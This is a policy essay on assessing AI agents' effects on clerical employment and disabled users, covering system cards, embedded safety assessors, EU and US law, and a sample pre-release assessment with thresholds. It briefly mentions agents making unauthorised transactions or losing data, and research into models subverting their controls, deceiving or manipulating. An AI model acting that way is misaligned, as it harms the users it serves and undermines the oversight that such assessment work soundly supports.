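OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points that the company considers most important about the launch. They cover cyberattacks, misuse, alignment and monitoring, but not jobs or disabled users. One point, relevant to both, is that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in simulated workplaces. This should make the agent safer for a blind user, but the result doesn't show whether that user could tell what the agent had done.

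The companies' safety frameworks help explain the gap. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harms, such as from biological weapons and cyberattacks. A gradual decline in clerical hiring doesn't fit either. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, had a short section on economic impacts.

Outside assessors don't fill the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their own descriptions are more specific:

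- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- METR, which also has staff working inside Anthropic, studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

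The fourth organisation, Goodfire, specialises in how models work internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Even with full access, these teams would be looking for other problems.

The arrangement could still be a model for assessing effects on jobs and accessibility. Labour economists and disabled testers could work inside a company under similar terms, with the right to publish what they find.

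### Do impact statements change anything?

The 2024 call to consider agents' effects on employment appeared in a research paper's impact statement. Such statements take little effort to write, but researchers usually write them after the work is finished. A later paper copied the 2024 statement word for word.

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required papers to include a section on the broader impact of the work. It replaced the section with a checklist the following year. The requirement may have prompted some authors to think about harms, but authors who wrote the section just before the deadline could hardly change experiments they had already finished.

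A review at Stanford University came earlier and had more effect. Researchers applying for certain AI grants had to describe their project's risks to society and discuss them with a panel before they received the money. In a survey after the first round, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. This was self-reported, so the real influence may have been smaller. But the result suggests that assessment works better when someone can still change the plan and has a reason to.

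### What the law requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act that might seem to cover clerical agents apply only to "high-risk" systems. In employment, these include software that selects job applicants, monitors workers or helps decide whom to promote or dismiss. An agent that types invoices into a ledger is generally not high-risk, even if it replaces the person who did that work.

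For high-risk systems, the Act divides the duties between developers and those who use the systems:

| | Before release or use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including EU accessibility rules | Monitor the system and report serious incidents |
| Employers | Tell affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to the system | Monitor its operation and keep records |
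| Public bodies and some private firms | Assess its impact on fundamental rights | Update the assessment when circumstances change |

The private firms in the last row include those that provide public services and those that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment.

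In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to assess "systemic" risks. The code of practice for these developers lists four risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code doesn't list mass displacement of workers, but a developer could decide that it also counts.

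European labour law covers more of these cases than the AI Act does. In firms above a certain size (50 employees, or 20 at a single site, depending on the country), employers must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change substantially how work is organised. They must also consult before collective redundancies. In Germany, an employer must inform the works council, an elected body of employees, when it plans to use AI in working procedures. A payroll clerk there could therefore learn about an agent before the employer introduced it, whether or not the AI Act classed it as high-risk.

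US federal law imposes no general duty to assess an AI system's effect on jobs before using it. Under the WARN Act, employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs. The notice gives workers time to look for another job, but it comes after the employer has decided to dismiss them. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing its version of the notice whether automation contributed to the layoffs. An employer that reduces its staff by leaving vacancies unfilled doesn't have to give notice.

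The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a Senate bill introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill. This would give researchers some of the employment data they lack. But the bill would place no duty on the agent's developer, and employers would report these decisions only after making them.

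American employers with a union generally have to bargain over how automation will affect their workers. Most private-sector clerks don't belong to a union, so they may not learn about an agent until their employer deploys it.

### Should assessment be compulsory?

Clerks and many disabled users have little say in whether a firm buys an agent, which is the main reason to require an assessment before deployment. The developer wants to sell the agent and the employer wants to save money, and neither bears the full harm if a clerk can't find another job or a blind employee can't check the agent's work. The developer also learns what the agent can do before anyone else does, and even a few months' notice could help a clerk decide whether to train for another job.

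Critics can fairly object that exposure scores have predicted hiring poorly, and that a bad forecast might frighten people out of occupations that turn out to be safe. This is a good argument against banning an agent because of a forecast, but a weaker one against requiring the developer to measure how much office work the agent does acceptably and what that costs.

Delay is a more serious objection when the users are disabled. If an agent would save 100,000 blind users ten minutes a day, an eight-week delay would mean they lose about 930,000 hours. A developer could avoid some of this loss by running the trials alongside its existing safety tests and giving disabled people early access. But if the agent often submits wrong forms without the user noticing, a delay could save them more trouble than it causes.

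Cost is mainly a problem for small developers. Running all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index would cost at most $36,000 in AI fees, at the limit of $150 per project. Paying forty participants $50 an hour for six hours would add $12,000. Staff and graders would cost considerably more. The total would still be small for a company that sells agents to thousands of offices, but it could be prohibitive for a three-person start-up. A law could exempt products with few users, as the European Accessibility Act exempts the smallest service providers.

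Developers may also worry about losing customers to foreign rivals that skip the assessment. A rule that applied to every agent sold in a country, wherever the developer was based, would reduce that problem.

The case for compulsory accessibility trials is strong because they measure problems the developer can fix. For effects on employment, requiring measurement and notice makes more sense than making a release depend on predicted job losses.

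### An assessment for one agent

Suppose a company plans to sell businesses an agent for payroll and accounts, and to offer it to individuals for filling in forms and making payments. The following assessment would take about eight weeks before release and six months afterwards. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Test | Measure | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks from ten firms, graded by their supervisors | Cost of a correct result, including checking and redoing | At most half a clerk's cost on 30% of tasks | Release to businesses in stages, with notice to workers |
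| 40 disabled people, each doing 12 tasks, half with the agent and half with their usual tools | Tasks completed | Fewer with the agent | No marketing as an accessibility aid |
| The same trial | Wrong payments or forms that the user doesn't notice | Any in 120 attempts | Fix and retest before release for these tasks |
| Inspection with a keyboard and a screen reader | Approval steps the user can't operate | Any | Fix before release |
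| 100 offices, half starting six months later | Clerical hours compared with the offices that wait | A fall of 10% or more | Publish the result, and consult workers before wider use |

The developer would pay for the tests before release, and an independent group would run them and publish the results, including the failures. In the staged release, employers would supply figures for hours, vacancies, overtime and outsourced work. The outsourcing figures are needed because a firm that sent its payroll to a contractor would otherwise appear to have saved that time by using the agent.

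The first threshold depends on cost because an employer has little reason to replace a clerk with an agent that costs as much. Crossing it would mean that enough office work could be automated cheaply to justify monitoring the effects after release, but it would not block the release.

Even if an agent makes no unnoticed errors in 120 attempts, its true rate of such errors could be as high as about 2.5%, so it should still ask for confirmation before making payments.

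The developer would need to repeat the office tasks after each major upgrade. If the share of acceptable results rose by ten percentage points, the developer would have to tell employers, and those that had promised to consult their workers would have a reason to reopen the consultation.
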